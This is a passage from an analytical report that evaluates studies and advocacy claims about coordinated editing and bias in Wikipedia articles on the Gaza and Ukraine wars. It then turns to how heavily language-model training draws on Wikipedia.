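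These rulings are the best evidence of organised editing because they are based on people asking others to edit or vote, and they show that both sides did it. The Committee didn't try to establish how much text the campaigns changed.

### Inferring coordination from timing

The ADL based its main claim in *Editing for Hate* on the public record of edits. Its researchers and a partner group, Builders for Tomorrow, looked for the shortest gaps between edits on pages about Israel, Jews or the Palestinians. They chose 30 people, whom they call "bad-faith editors". Six of the 30 were already under topic bans. The ADL (2025) had earlier accused five of the editors banned in January of a campaign against its credibility, so it was already in a dispute with members of the group when it published its counts.

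The researchers compared the 30 with three other sets of 30 editors:

| Group of 30 editors | Messages mentioning one another, past 12 months | Edits within an hour of each other on the same page, 10 years | The same, past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused by the ADL | 1,012 | 71,855 | 19,605 |
| Most active on the Gaza war article | 234 | 45,925 | 16,063 |
| Most active on the article about China-US relations | 36 | 4,961 | 815 |
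| Random choice from the 5,000 most active editors | 6 | 486 | 42 |

The last two rows add little because thirty people drawn at random from all of Wikipedia seldom edit the same pages, as the ADL concedes. The row for the Gaza war article is the useful one, but the ADL chose its 30 editors for the short time between their edits and then offered that short time as evidence of coordination. This is a basic problem with the method, because almost any set of busy editors chosen that way would stand out.

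The accused group was also more than twice as active as the others, and more edits produce more coincidences. It had only 1.6 times as many close edits as the Gaza war group over ten years, and 1.2 times as many in the last year, so activity alone could explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't clear the 30 accused editors either, because they spread their work over more than 10,000 articles, which should make chance meetings rarer. The count also includes opponents, and two editors who revert each other within the hour are probably not working together.

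The ADL's report has two errors in its figures, which would matter little if its method were sound. The summary puts the group's communication at up to 18 times that of comparable editors, while the body gives 28 and 168 times for two of the groups. The report also states that the Gaza war editors made more close edits in the past year, but its own numbers show the reverse.

The voting record is stronger evidence of coordination. When members of the accused group took part in the same discussions about keeping or deleting articles, they agreed 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the Gaza war editors. They clearly shared a point of view, but people who do can vote alike without instructions. Such a bloc can get its framing adopted in a formal discussion even if its members never speak privately. The ADL also noticed that some members edited for up to eight hours without a break, and it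 raises the possibility that someone pays them, though a retired enthusiast could edit for that long too.

The Wikimedia Foundation told Duffy that the report contained "unsupported and problematic claims" and that the ADL had not asked it for context. Tech for Palestine's *Israel is Attacking Wikipedia (to manipulate AI)* (2026) alleges that the ADL picked editors it disliked and fitted statistics to a conclusion it already held. The ADL's selection of editors was circular, which is a problem whatever its motive.

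### Whether surviving text is biased text

The ADL returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Damage Done*. According to Israel National News, the report found that 91% of one banned editor's work was still in place on six prominent articles, including "Hamas", "Zionism" and "Gaza war". The ADL objects that nobody systematically reviewed what the banned editors had written. The objection is fair, because no volunteer is responsible for rereading a banned colleague's work.

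But the 91% figure measures how much text survives. The ADL would need to show how much of an ordinary prolific editor's work survives on the same pages, and how much of the surviving text is framing rather than dates, names and references. In 2007 the computer scientists Thomas Adler and Luca de Alfaro built a reputation system for Wikipedia that interpreted survival the opposite way, raising an editor's standing when other people left their text alone. On a closely watched article, a sentence may survive because hundreds of people read it and found nothing wrong, or because those who objected had given up, and the percentage cannot distinguish between the two.

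The same difficulty affects the ADL's findings about who is editing now. It identified 19 active accounts, eight from the original group and 11 new ones. The new accounts had made the latest edit on roughly six in ten of the 229 articles that at least two of the 19 had edited. The ADL treats the latest edit as "effectively the page's current text", which is wrong because that edit may have changed only a small part of the page. The proportion is also hard to interpret without knowing whose edits the ADL counted. If it counted only those by the 19 accounts, the 11 new ones would have made 58% of the latest edits just by being as active as the other eight. If it counted everyone's edits, six in ten is a large share.

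Its figure of at least 89 reverts defending a sceptical framing on the pages about sexual violence on October 7 is better evidence of control, because a revert is a deliberate act directed at particular wording. To judge the figure, readers would want to know how many times the other side reverted, how many months the reverts spanned, and what the sources supported.

Shira Klein, a historian whose work the ADL cites, argues in The Forward's *Is Wikipedia a cesspool of antisemitism?* that the ADL would have to show that articles regularly state as fact ideas that depart from broad scholarly opinion, and that *Editing for Hate* doesn't show this. She also checked one of its examples, the removal in November 2023 of a line about Palestinian groups that seek Israel's destruction. The edit history shows that an editor deleted the line for bad grammar, and that others reworked it and restored it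 two days later. Klein does think Wikipedia can be distorted in this way. She and Jan Grabowski had compared articles with the scholarship and found about half a dozen editors rewriting the history of the Holocaust in Poland from a Polish nationalist position.

Her restored line weakens one of the ADL's examples but doesn't affect others, such as edits that removed peer-reviewed articles on suicide attacks and edits that removed references to the murder conviction of Samir Kuntar, a Lebanese militant. A full check would establish whether anyone reversed each edit, and whether the current article gives the matter the same weight as reliable sources do.

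Tech for Palestine says it checked every claim in both ADL reports and concludes that none of them is valid. It stresses that the ADL has not shown "a single false fact". That would be a good answer to a charge of fabrication, but it doesn't address emphasis, and some of the ADL's best examples are about the order of information and what is left out.

The two organisations also disagree about Arabic Wikipedia. The ADL found that its article on Hamas uses the group's vocabulary, calls suicide bombers "martyrs", has whole sections with one or two broken citations, and in one place uses the first person plural to praise mothers who raise their children for jihad. Tech for Palestine replies that the ADL relied on poor translations and misunderstood the context, including a hadith, a saying attributed to Muhammad. Context could well explain a quotation from religious literature, but an encyclopedia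 writing "we" about an armed movement is harder to excuse, if the ADL translated that passage correctly.

### Pro-Israel campaigns and pressure on editors

In November 2026, Tech for Palestine published a 223-page report whose main claim is that pro-Israel organisations have tried to manipulate Wikipedia for two decades and now do so partly to influence chatbots. It lists 17 such efforts since 2001, nine of them still active. They range from secret recruitment of editors by CAMERA, a pro-Israel media-monitoring group, to a "Wikipedia war room" and editing courses. Tech for Palestine compiled the list from public reporting and says nobody had put these cases in one place before.

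The list is useful because *Editing for Hate* concentrates on the other side. The list shows that organised pro-Israel editing is neither new nor rare, and the Committee's ruling in early 2024 supports that independently. But it includes only efforts that other people had already exposed, so it misses any that went unnoticed. It also groups secret recruitment, which breaks Wikipedia's rules, with courses that teach people to edit openly, which may not. Universities and museums run such courses too. The number of efforts doesn't measure their influence, and Tech for Palestine itself thinks the campaigns have had limited effect because of Wikipedia's editorial controls and its reliance on scholarship.

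Tech for Palestine's defence of its own conduct is weaker. It says that the ADL's data attribute only 260 edits to it over eight months, none of them to core articles on the conflict, and that one experienced editor makes more than that in a day. That comparison is exaggerated, since the most prolific editors Kurek and colleagues interviewed had made between 200,000 and 300,000 edits since 2011 or earlier, fewer than 70 a day on average. The number of edits is also irrelevant in a canvassing case, because the harm comes from helping new accounts past the threshold or organising votes, and a few well-timed votes can settle an article's title.

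Tech for Palestine presents the 2025 arbitration case as an attack by a well-resourced pro-Israel editor that ended in sanctions against six people. The same ruling banned two editors on the pro-Israel side. Like the ADL, Tech for Palestine is careless with some numbers. On one page it says pro-Israel groups donated $98 million to the politicians who criticised Wikipedia, and on another it says $96 million.

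The most serious part of its case is about pressure on editors. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, has announced plans to identify anonymous Wikipedia editors. Jonathan Greenblatt, the ADL's chief executive, has said that 45 full-time analysts are tracking editors, whom he called "weirdos with email addresses". According to Tech for Palestine, some editors have received death threats after someone published their identities. A bipartisan group of 23 members of Congress wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation citing *Editing for Hate*, and a House committee opened an investigation.

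The ADL in turn accuses the editors of intimidation. It describes insults, the use of "Zionist" as a slur, and one person who made 37% of their edits on administrative pages, including more than 5,000 reports against other editors. Both complaints can be true. An editor who faces a hostile colleague on the talk page may leave, and so may one who fears exposure at home, and the people who remain then decide the wording. Exposure is much more dangerous than hostility on the talk page because it affects a volunteer's life off the site.

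The ADL and Tech for Palestine agree that the pressure worked. In *Damage Done*, the ADL reports that coordinated editing fell by about 95% and credits congressional and federal scrutiny, enforcement by other editors, and its own reporting. Tech for Palestine quotes that list as an admission.

The 95% drop may be weaker evidence about coordination than either side assumes. Only eight of the original 30 editors were among the accounts that the ADL found active in 2026. Thirty editors form 435 possible pairs and eight form 28, a fall of 94%. If the ADL again counted edits that members of the group made close together, the departure of 22 people would produce nearly the whole drop, even if the other eight went on as before. Bans, fear, boredom and the end of the heaviest news coverage could each account for some of those departures. The drop is therefore equally consistent with a conspiracy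 that scrutiny broke up and with like-minded volunteers who drifted away or were scared off.

### Russia and Ukraine

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, many people expected to find a state operation on English Wikipedia. Miller, Smith and colleagues looked for one in *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022). They worked for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, and the firm CASM Technology. They started with the 86 human editors of the article on the Russo-Ukrainian war, which began in 2014, whom Wikipedia had since blocked. It had blocked 41 of them for suspected sock puppetry, in which one person deceptively uses several accounts, or after a related check.

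The 86 blocked editors had made 681 of the article's 7,905 edits. Analysts found links to state-affiliated sites in 22 of the 681 and judged that 16 of those fitted Kremlin narratives. These 16 were about 2% of the blocked editors' edits to the article and 0.2% of all its edits. Some softened the language of pro-Western accounts, and others added Kremlin press releases.

Miller and colleagues chose accounts that Wikipedia had already blocked, which avoids the ADL's circularity because someone else had made the selection for other reasons. But they acknowledge that they had no comparison group of unblocked editors, so nobody can tell whether 22 is high. A link to a state site is also a poor sign of propaganda. Their list of such sites includes Ukraine's own state news agency, and when they followed the 86 across the rest of Wikipedia, the page with the most of these links was a list of traffic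 collisions. They don't claim to have shown coordination. The data end on 1 March 2022, five days after the invasion, so the data mainly cover the eight years before it.

Kurek and colleagues interviewed experienced editors in late 2023 and early 2024. The editors saw a great deal of disruption from both Russia-aligned and Ukraine-aligned accounts, but no clear evidence that a state was behind either. One thought that any disinformation campaign was "at best" a disorganised one. Several suspected that most of the Russia-aligned accounts belonged to private individuals who believed what they saw on state television.

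One interviewee described crude coordination on the Azerbaijani side of the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict: recruitment on Facebook, wording copied from government press releases, and photographs of the president that only an official photographer could have taken. Another suspected that someone had paid Russia-aligned editors between 2014 and 2016, because they worked office hours, made the same change in article after article, and never protested when an administrator blocked them. After 2022 the interviewees saw little like this. A skilled operation would avoid leaving such signs, so their impression is stronger evidence against a clumsy campaign than against a careful one. States do attempt careful campaigns. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, in a rare direct intervention, banned seven users linked to a group in mainland China and removed administrator powers from 12 more over what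 it called infiltration.

Experienced partisans on both sides applied Wikipedia's policies strictly when that helped them and loosely when it didn't, a practice editors call wiki-lawyering. Russia-aligned editors pressed for a firm neo-Nazi label on Ukraine's Azov Brigade and a softer one on Russia's Wagner Group. Ukraine-aligned editors kept the battle of Bakhmut marked "ongoing" after Russia had captured the city, arguing that reliable sources had not called it an outright Russian victory. One of them cited a style guideline and a lack of acceptable sources to keep Russia's claimed annexation of Donetsk out of the city's summary box. A framing defended by citing policy is harder to remove than one defended by reverting edits, because its opponents must first win an argument about the rules.

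Dammak and Lemmerich, whose work Kurek and colleagues summarise, studied articles on the war in the English, Russian and Ukrainian editions. In all three, the share of edits that were reverted rose in the week after the invasion and returned to normal within two weeks. They attribute the fall to tighter editing restrictions and growing agreement. The restrictions could have reduced reverts even if objectors still rejected the text, because many of them could no longer edit it. In the English edition, some objectors moved to the talk pages, where the interviewees continued to encounter them.

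Outside Wikipedia, the Russian state acted openly. Its courts fined the Wikimedia Foundation, but the fines didn't get the articles removed. The Foundation is an American organisation whose staff don't write the articles, so fining it doesn't penalise the editors or change the text. Arresting an editor, as Belarus did with Mark Bernstein, puts far more pressure on the people who write them.

### Why the two conflicts went differently

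Sources are probably the largest part of the explanation. English Wikipedia had ruled out the main Russian state outlets before the invasion, and the sources it accepts mostly describe the war in similar terms. A Russia-aligned editor would therefore have nothing acceptable to cite, however often they reverted. On Israel and the Palestinians, accepted newspapers, scholars and UN bodies disagree with one another, so both sides can build a case that satisfies the rules. The outcome can then depend more on how many editors each side has and how persistent they are.

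The two conflicts also attract different editors. Israel-Palestine has had two groups of committed editors for about two decades, many of them with tens of thousands of edits and a thorough knowledge of procedure. They easily meet the 500-edit threshold, which keeps out newcomers who might dilute their influence. In the Ukrainian case, much of the disruption came from new accounts, which the threshold shut out of the main article within 12 hours, though not off its talk page. Organised groups outside Wikipedia, with staff and volunteers who work in English, take a steady interest in the Israel-Palestine conflict. The Kremlin's efforts over Wikipedia were most visible in Russian courts and mostly concerned what people inside Russia could read.

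Some of the contrast may come from who did the research. Two organisations with a stake in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict looked for coordination on the other side and used loose criteria to identify it. Most of what we know about Ukraine comes from researchers with no obvious side, including one team that asked 13 editors for their impressions. Nobody seems to have applied the ADL's timing test to the editors who updated the invasion article minute by minute in its first week, though they would very likely have failed it.

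## How bias in conflict articles is measured

Measuring bias in an article requires a standard to compare its text with. Data on who edits the article, and how often, can't show whether the text is fair. Researchers and campaigners have compared articles on wars with the same articles in other languages, with earlier versions, with Wikipedia's own rules and with a deliberately altered copy. One researcher has also scored the sentiment of Wikipedia's wording, but about politicians rather than wars. An article can pass one of these tests and fail another, and some of the people who chose the standards had a stake in the result.

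### Other language editions

A war between countries that speak different languages usually has a Wikipedia article in each side's language. The psychologist Aileen Oeberst and colleagues compared such articles in 2020 to look for ingroup bias, the tendency to present one's own group more favourably. In their first study, trained raters scored translated articles about the same conflicts, such as the Spanish and English articles on the Falklands War of 1982 between Argentina and Britain. The articles systematically favoured the side that spoke their language and presented its opponent as more immoral and more responsible for the conflict.

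Comparing the language versions of an article can reveal bias even if one side was more to blame. Suppose raters read the English and Spanish articles on the Falklands War and score each side's responsibility from 1 to 7. Argentina might get 6 and Britain 2 based on the English article, and 5 and 3 based on the Spanish one. Argentina scores higher in both, which is reasonable given that it invaded the islands, but the gap is four points in English and two in Spanish. The difference between those gaps is evidence of ingroup bias, because each article is more favorable to its own side than the other article is. It doesn't show which article is further from the truth.

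The second study covered only the opening sections of articles, but it included many more conflicts and used many participants instead of the few trained coders. The researchers could therefore analyse each conflict separately, and the results varied considerably. Bias was stronger for more recent conflicts and for those where a larger share of the article's top editors belonged to the ingroup. A third study ruled out the translations and the raters' own nationality as explanations. The link with the editors' nationality is still a correlation. A war that matters a great deal to a country may both attract more editors from that country and give them more one-sided books and newspapers to cite.

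In *Linguistic evidence of in-group bias in English and Spanish Wikipedia articles*, Álvarez, Oeberst and colleagues (2020) used appraisal analysis, which classifies how writers express attitudes. They found associations between ingroup bias and "engagement" wordings, which signal how far a writer leaves room for other views. For example, "Some historians argue that Britain provoked the war" leaves room that "Britain provoked the war" does not. Editors of the "Gaza genocide" article were arguing over the same choice between attributing a claim and stating it as fact. In *Memory and media in the twenty-first century*, Efimova and Hutmacher (2026) report that Oeberst and others have since found ingroup bias in the pictures of conflict articles too. Text-only training data would leave out this part of the framing.

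*How article category in Wikipedia determines the heterogeneity of its editors* studies who edits articles, not what they write. Based on this, its authors expect the risk of bias to be greatest in articles about a country whose people are already overrepresented among an edition's editors.

The bias in either Falklands article might come from editors faithfully summarising the reliable sources in their own language. An article that relied heavily on one country's press would still fall short of Wikipedia's neutrality rule.

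A more serious limitation is that English Wikipedia has no obvious ingroup in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, since people from many countries write it. The method works for comparing Hebrew with Arabic articles, or Russian with Ukrainian ones, but it can't establish whether the English article on either war is slanted.

*Converging “Truths”?*, a 2025 working paper that its authors still describe as in progress, also examines change over time. It tracks about two decades of edits to articles on more than 100 battles, most of them fought long before living memory, in 14 main language editions. The researchers measure disagreement using both numbers and text.

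The numerical measure compares the difference between the two armies' sizes or losses as reported in each edition. English sources on the Battle of Trafalgar (1805) give 30,000 French against 17,000 English, a difference of 13,000. French sources give 26,000 against 18,500, a difference of 7,500. The disagreement is therefore 5,500. Two editions with identical figures would score zero, however uneven the battle was.

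A language model converts the text of each version of an article into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, whatever their language. The researchers average the lists for the 2020 versions in more than 50 languages and measure how far any other version's list is from that average.

Articles in the winners' languages appeared about two years earlier than those in uninvolved languages, and articles in the losers' languages about one year earlier. First versions in the winners' languages were also nearly twice as long as those in uninvolved languages, and closer to the multilingual average. The differences then shrank. Until 2007, the French article on the Battle of Aspern-Essling (1809) claimed a French victory and the German article an Austrian one. The French article now describes an Austrian victory without strategic consequences. The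 two editions' figures for French casualties, once 9,000 apart, are now 26,500 and 27,000.

The researchers think that editors fixed contradictions between language editions because links between the editions and standard summary boxes made figures easy to compare. In battles the researchers could track from before the articles were linked, disagreement over relative casualties fell from more than 15,000 to 5,000 within three months and vanished after a little over a year. But few articles had usable figures from before linking. One comparison had only 62, of which 43 gave casualties. Disagreement over troop strengths rose after linking and took more than a year to start falling.

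The average of many editions may also be wrong. Editors of small editions often translate from large ones, so a mistake in the English article could enter the average dozens of times, and a winner's account could look like the middle view because other editions had copied it. The researchers can fairly reply that they need the average only as a fixed point for tracking movement, and that their casualty comparison doesn't use it. Even so, editions can move closer together without becoming more accurate.

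Earlier versions are measured against those from 2020, but most articles started short and grew. Their early versions would therefore be further from the 2020 versions even if nobody had ever disagreed about the battle. Some of the measured convergence is probably just growth. The longer articles in the winners' languages may also have looked more central because of their length.

Old battles such as Aspern-Essling are also easy cases. Courts don't fine the Wikimedia Foundation over them, and Oeberst's team found weaker bias in articles about older conflicts. Wikipedia's language editions may eventually converge in their accounts of Gaza or Ukraine, but developers are already training models on the current versions.

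### Earlier versions of the same article

Comparing an article with its older versions avoids translation and holds the subject constant. In 2025 the World Jewish Congress, an international federation of Jewish communities, published a catalogue by Shlomit Aharoni Lir, a lecturer and research fellow at the University of Haifa, that compares older and newer opening paragraphs of seven English articles. The newer version is always from 28 March 2025, but the older one is from July 2023 for "Zionism", September 2024 for "Mujahideen Brigades" and 2008 for "Jerusalem".

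Comparing versions of an article shows exactly how its wording changed. In 2023 the "Zionism" article described a movement for a Jewish homeland in the Land of Israel, based on a long Jewish attachment to it. By 2025 it described the colonisation of Palestine and stated that Zionists wanted as much land and as few Palestinian Arabs as possible. An editor whom the Arbitration Committee later barred from the topic had added that statement on 11 November 2024. The introduction to "Israeli–Palestinian peace process" lost its mention of Israel's treaties with Egypt and Jordan. The opening of the article on the Mujahideen Brigades, an armed group in Gaza, changed from calling them a "militant group" to calling them a "movement".

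Aharoni Lir stresses that most readers see only the first paragraphs of an article, so moving a fact further down nearly hides it. This is a good argument about human readers, but a model in training usually processes the whole article. It would still learn from a fact that editors had moved, though not from one they had deleted.

In some of the catalogue's examples, the older version of an article may be the slanted one. In 2008 the "Jerusalem" article called the city Israel's capital without qualification, although Palestinians and many governments dispute this. The 2025 version says that both Israel and the State of Palestine claim it as their capital. Aharoni Lir objects that this blurs the difference between West Jerusalem and the contested east, but under Wikipedia's neutrality rule the change is arguably an improvement. Aharoni Lir also considers both versions of "1948 Palestine war"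 biased against Israel, because neither introduction mentions that the war began with Arab attacks on the Jewish community. By that assessment, the older text can't be a neutral baseline.

Comparing two versions of an article can show which way it moved, even if the older version wasn't neutral. But Aharoni Lir chose the seven articles because they reflect what she regards as distortions, and gave no rule for choosing the older dates, so the catalogue can't show how common such changes are. Some of the changes may also reflect new scholarship or events, since a major war began between most of the paired versions. A stronger test would cover every article in the topic, use the same earlier date for all of them, and have raters judge each pair without knowing which version was newer.

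Parts of the catalogue do not use its measure of bias at all. Eric Mechoulan, a historian who comments on "Zionism" line by line, mostly compares the article with his own view of history. He argues, for example, that no Palestinian people existed before the 1960s, a claim many historians reject. He also calls it "obviously false" that Israel controlled 78% of Mandatory Palestine after the 1948 war, because he counts Jordan as part of that territory. Later in the catalogue, Aharoni Lir criticises editors for removing a passage with the same 78% figure from another article.

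### Wikipedia's own rules

Bias in conflict articles can be measured against Wikipedia's own rules, which its editors have already accepted and so can't dismiss as an outsider's preference. The World Jewish Congress' *Captured Knowledge* checks nine articles in the Arabic edition, as they stood on 13 December 2025, against the neutrality and sourcing policies. The Arabic edition's neutrality policy closely resembles the English one.

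Many of the reported violations are in the articles' own voice. The Arabic article on the October 7 attacks is titled "Operation Al-Aqsa Flood", Hamas's name for them. The articles call dead attackers "martyrs" and Israel "the occupation" or "the Zionist entity", and they dismiss UN findings of sexual violence as propaganda. The Arabic article about that violence has about 500 words, compared with more than 8,000 in the English one. The two editions were still far apart more than two years after the attacks, although readers can switch between them with a click, so links between editions evidently don't produce agreement quickly during a war.

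A writer can report that a group calls its dead "martyrs" without also calling them that, even if, as an Arabic editor could argue, "martyr" and "resistance" are ordinary words in Arabic journalism and the article follows its sources. The researchers print the main Arabic terms beside their translations, so Arabic speakers can check them. This is useful because Tech for Palestine has complained that the ADL mistranslated Arabic Wikipedia.

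Some of the researchers' source counts are stronger evidence of bias than others. In the article on Saraya al-Quds, the armed wing of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, 19 of the 39 references link to the group's own website. No reading of Wikipedia's sourcing rules supports relying on a group's own website for about half the references in an article about it. Across the whole Arabic edition, the researchers counted 68,166 links to 32 outlets they consider state media or terrorist propaganda. About two-thirds of those links go to Qatari state media, mostly Al Jazeera, which English Wikipedia rates generally reliable. The total is much less alarming to anyone who accepts that rating.

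Arabic Wikipedia has over 4,900 links, more than all other editions combined, to 16 outlets that the World Jewish Congress classes as produced by or affiliated with terrorist groups. Some of that imbalance is expected, because Hamas and Hezbollah publish mainly in Arabic. It would be fairer to compare the Arabic count with how often the Hebrew edition cites the Israeli army or the Russian edition cites the Kremlin.

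The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli think tank, has published two papers by Aharoni Lir, who also wrote the English catalogue. Like the catalogue, both papers accuse editors of breaking the neutrality rule. She wrote the first, *The English Wikipedia as an Arena of the Anti-Israeli Struggle* (2025), in collaboration with BrightMind, an organisation she advises, and with support from Israel's National Cyber Directorate and its Directorate of Defense Research and Development. The Israeli state therefore helped to pay for the research, which is a good reason to ask how she chose her examples, though it doesn't make them false.

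Editors renamed the articles "Nir Yitzhak massacre" and "Holit massacre", about Hamas's October 7 attacks on two communities, replacing "massacre" with "attack" in each title. Aharoni Lir regards this as minimising what happened. Judging the new titles by Wikipedia's policy would first require a survey of what reliable sources call each event, which the paper doesn't include. A second check would be whether editors apply the same standard to Palestinian victims. If they require less evidence to use "massacre" in titles such as "Nuseirat rescue and massacre", they are breaking their own rule, whatever the sources call Nir Yitzhak.

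The paper also objects that the "Gaza genocide" article relies heavily on Israel's critics and doesn't balance them with other views. By November 2026 the article included opposing views, though not near the top. An unequal number of citations breaks Wikipedia's neutrality rule only if it misrepresents the balance of reliable sources.

The second paper, *Wikipedia as Infrastructure for Knowledge Poisoning* (Lir, 2026), mostly argues for treating biased articles as a strategic threat to Israel. It describes a network of about 100 hostile editors, while the 2025 paper put the coordinated group at around 40, and neither explains who counts as a member. The 2026 paper's most substantial evidence comes from Lir's interviews with 19 veteran Jewish editors, who described moving from idealism to conflict, exhaustion and, for some, withdrawal from the topic. Such departures could slant articles, but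 the interviews don't measure bias in the text.

Lir also compares Wikipedia's "Zionism" article with those in two rival encyclopedias, Grokipedia and Justapedia, and considers theirs factual and balanced. This comparison is circular because the rivals' neutrality is as much in question as Wikipedia's. It shows only that they present Zionism in a way she finds accurate. The paper recommends developing metrics of bias, but warns that automated tools alone can't determine whether an article is biased.

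### The sentiment of words

An automated measure can cover far more text than a person could read. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) scored how positively or negatively English Wikipedia mentions 1,628 political terms, mostly names of politicians, journalists and organisations. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the study. Rozado took the terms largely from existing lists, which limited his freedom to pick convenient examples. For each term, he sampled up to 200 paragraphs from an October 2022 copy of Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each mention positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and he averaged the results. A politician with 40 positive, 100 neutral and 60 negative mentions would score −0.1.

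Rozado found a mild to moderate tendency in Wikipedia articles to associate right-of-centre figures with more negative sentiment than left-of-centre ones. It appeared among recent US presidents, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices, governors, Western prime ministers and American journalists. He found no such difference for American think tanks, and only a negligible one for British members of parliament. The British result is some evidence that the labelling model did not create the difference, because a model with a general bias against conservatives should have rated British ones more negatively too.

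However, sentiment may reflect what happened to a person or what they did. A politician who goes to prison will have a more negative article than one who doesn't, even if both articles are fair. Rozado considers a related objection, that conservatives may express more negative emotion and Wikipedia only reports it. He replies that the research on this is divided, and that he told the model to label how the text treats the person, not what the person says. That instruction prevents some misreadings of quotations but doesn't account for events. When he tested the method on uncontroversial terms, Joseph Goebbels scored badly and Nelson Mandela scored well, which he took as a sign that it worked. Negative sentiment is therefore sometimes accurate, and the score can't show how much of it is bias.

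Sentiment scores would be a seriously misleading measure of bias in articles about war. An accurate article about a massacre will contain many negative sentences about the army that committed it, so its score would wrongly suggest bias against that army. Comparing articles about similar acts by opposing sides would help, but somebody would first have to decide which acts were similar.

An older method counts loaded phrases instead of measuring emotion. Rozado recounts that Greenstein and Zhu compared how often Wikipedia used terms favoured by Democrats in Congress, such as "Iraq war", and terms favoured by Republicans, such as "war on terror". They found that the Democrats' terms were more common. This method comes closer to measuring framing, because the politicians' own usage links each term to a party. It still can't show that equal use would be neutral, since one party's term may also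 be the ordinary name.

Rozado also trained word embeddings on Wikipedia and found a mild to moderate correlation between their political associations and those in OpenAI's embeddings. He suggests that Wikipedia's bias may be spreading into AI systems, but acknowledges that some other factor could influence both. Shared newspaper sources are an obvious possibility.

### An altered copy

In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a leading figure among Russian Wikipedia's editors, launched Ruwiki, a fork (a separately edited copy) of the Russian edition, revised to comply with Russian law. Medeyko denies working for the government, though others have described the project as state-sponsored. Ruwiki is an example of Wikipedia text rewritten to suit one party to the war, and a program can match many of the changed sentences with the originals.

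In a 2025 study, Trokhymovych and colleagues collected the fork's edits from May to September 2023, across 1.9 million page titles, and classified the changes. Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026), in *Modeling Linguistic Imprints of War Propaganda in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, report that the study found the fork's editors removed words such as "war" and "invasion", gave occupied regions Kremlin-approved names and often deleted references to Ukraine. With European Union funding, Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb then took 13,048 articles from three categories of change linked to the invasion: disputed territory, terminology about Ukraine, and sanctions. After they removed most of the duplicated sentences, 92,629 sentences remained.

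They compared the two vocabularies using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of word frequencies predicts another. For the original O and the changed copy C, the formula is:

D(O ∥ C) = Σ p(word | O) × log₂ [ p(word | O) / p(word | C) ]

Here p(word | O) is the word's share of the original text, p(word | C) is its share of the copy, and the sum runs over all words.

Suppose the only words are "war" and "operation". "War" makes up 80% of the original and 40% of the copy, while "operation" makes up 20% of the original and 60% of the copy. "War" is twice as common in the original, so it contributes 0.8 × log₂(2) = 0.80. "Operation" is a third as common there, so it contributes 0.2 × log₂(⅓) = −0.32. The total is 0.48 bits per word, which is the average extra space needed to encode the original using a code designed for the copy's word frequencies instead of its own.

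Starting from the copy gives a different answer. "Operation" contributes 0.6 × log₂(3) = 0.95 and "war" contributes 0.4 × log₂(½) = −0.40, for a total of 0.55. The individual contributions are the most useful part because they show that "war" is distinctive of the original and "operation" of the copy.

On the real texts, Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb got 0.684 bits starting from the original and 0.415 starting from the fork. They describe the difference, 0.269, as the number of extra bits needed to encode the original with the fork, but by their own formula that number is 0.684. This error doesn't affect their main analysis, in which they sorted the 50 most distinctive words of each version by topic.

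| Topic of the distinctive words | Original | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian references and administrative details | 22% | 0% |
| Direct words for war | 20% | 0% |
| Ukrainian territory and local government | 19% | 0% |
| Ukraine's statehood | 13% | 0% |
| Direct words for occupation or annexation | 9% | 0% |
| Russian territory and local government | 0% | 34% |
| Renamed places | 0% | 20% |
| Euphemisms for war | 0% | 14% |
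| Recognition of the Russian-backed Donetsk and Luhansk republics | 0% | 10% |
| Sanctions | 0% | 8% |

A zero means that "war" isn't among the words that set the fork apart from the original, though the fork may still use it. The percentages describe kinds of words, not the number of edits. Many of the words about Russian territory come from a few template sentences that are repeated across articles about villages and that the researchers had not fully removed.

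The changes are often small. The fork's editors deleted Ukrainian postal and telephone codes, and dropped "Autonomous" from "Autonomous Republic of Crimea", Ukraine's official name for the peninsula. They brought back Krasnoarmeysk, the Soviet name of a district that Ukraine renamed Pokrovsk in 2016. They replaced "annexation" with "inclusion" or "entry" into Russia, and more often deleted direct words for the war than replaced them. A reader who looks up a village might learn that it is in Russia without learning that anyone disputes this. *Interpretable Computational Approaches to Propaganda*, a short 2026 conference paper, compares the same edits with Russian media. The fork differs from the original much as Russian state media differ from Russian social media. State media favour euphemisms and territorial claims, while people on social media write more directly about war and soldiers.

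Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much two texts differ, not how accurate either one is, so it can't settle whether the fork's editors slanted the text or, as the fork's supporters could say, corrected a slanted original. Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb also studied only changes that Trokhymovych's team had already labelled as knowledge manipulation, so they could describe how the fork's editors reframed the war but could not test whether they had reframed it.

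The fork's edits are the best answer to its supporters. An editor who thought the Russian article one-sided could have added Russia's position and named who holds it. The fork's editors instead deleted statements that Russia had violated Ukraine's territorial integrity, and they followed a legal requirement rather than surveying sources. Because they were writing to satisfy one party's laws, their deletions also show in detail which wordings in Russian Wikipedia count as contested under the definition used for framing.

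## How much weight training gives to Wikipedia

The second premise of the inheritance argument is that articles on conflicts enter training in large enough quantities to matter. Developers of some well-known older models did weight Wikipedia above ordinary web text, as people who make the argument often say, but recent practice varies by developer. In the two best-documented recent recipes, the models were trained on less text from Wikipedia itself than text that other models had generated from it.

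### Shares and passes

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Two numbers describe how much weight a source gets:

share = tokens read from the source ÷ all tokens read

passes = tokens read from the source ÷ tokens the source contains

Wikipedia is small compared with the web, so it can be a tiny share of the training data even if a model is trained on it several times. If Wikipedia contains 4 billion tokens and a model is trained on it three times, those 12 billion tokens are 12% of a training run of 100 billion tokens, but only 0.12% of a run of 10 trillion. To find out whether developers favour Wikipedia over web text, we therefore have to compare how many times the model is trained on each.

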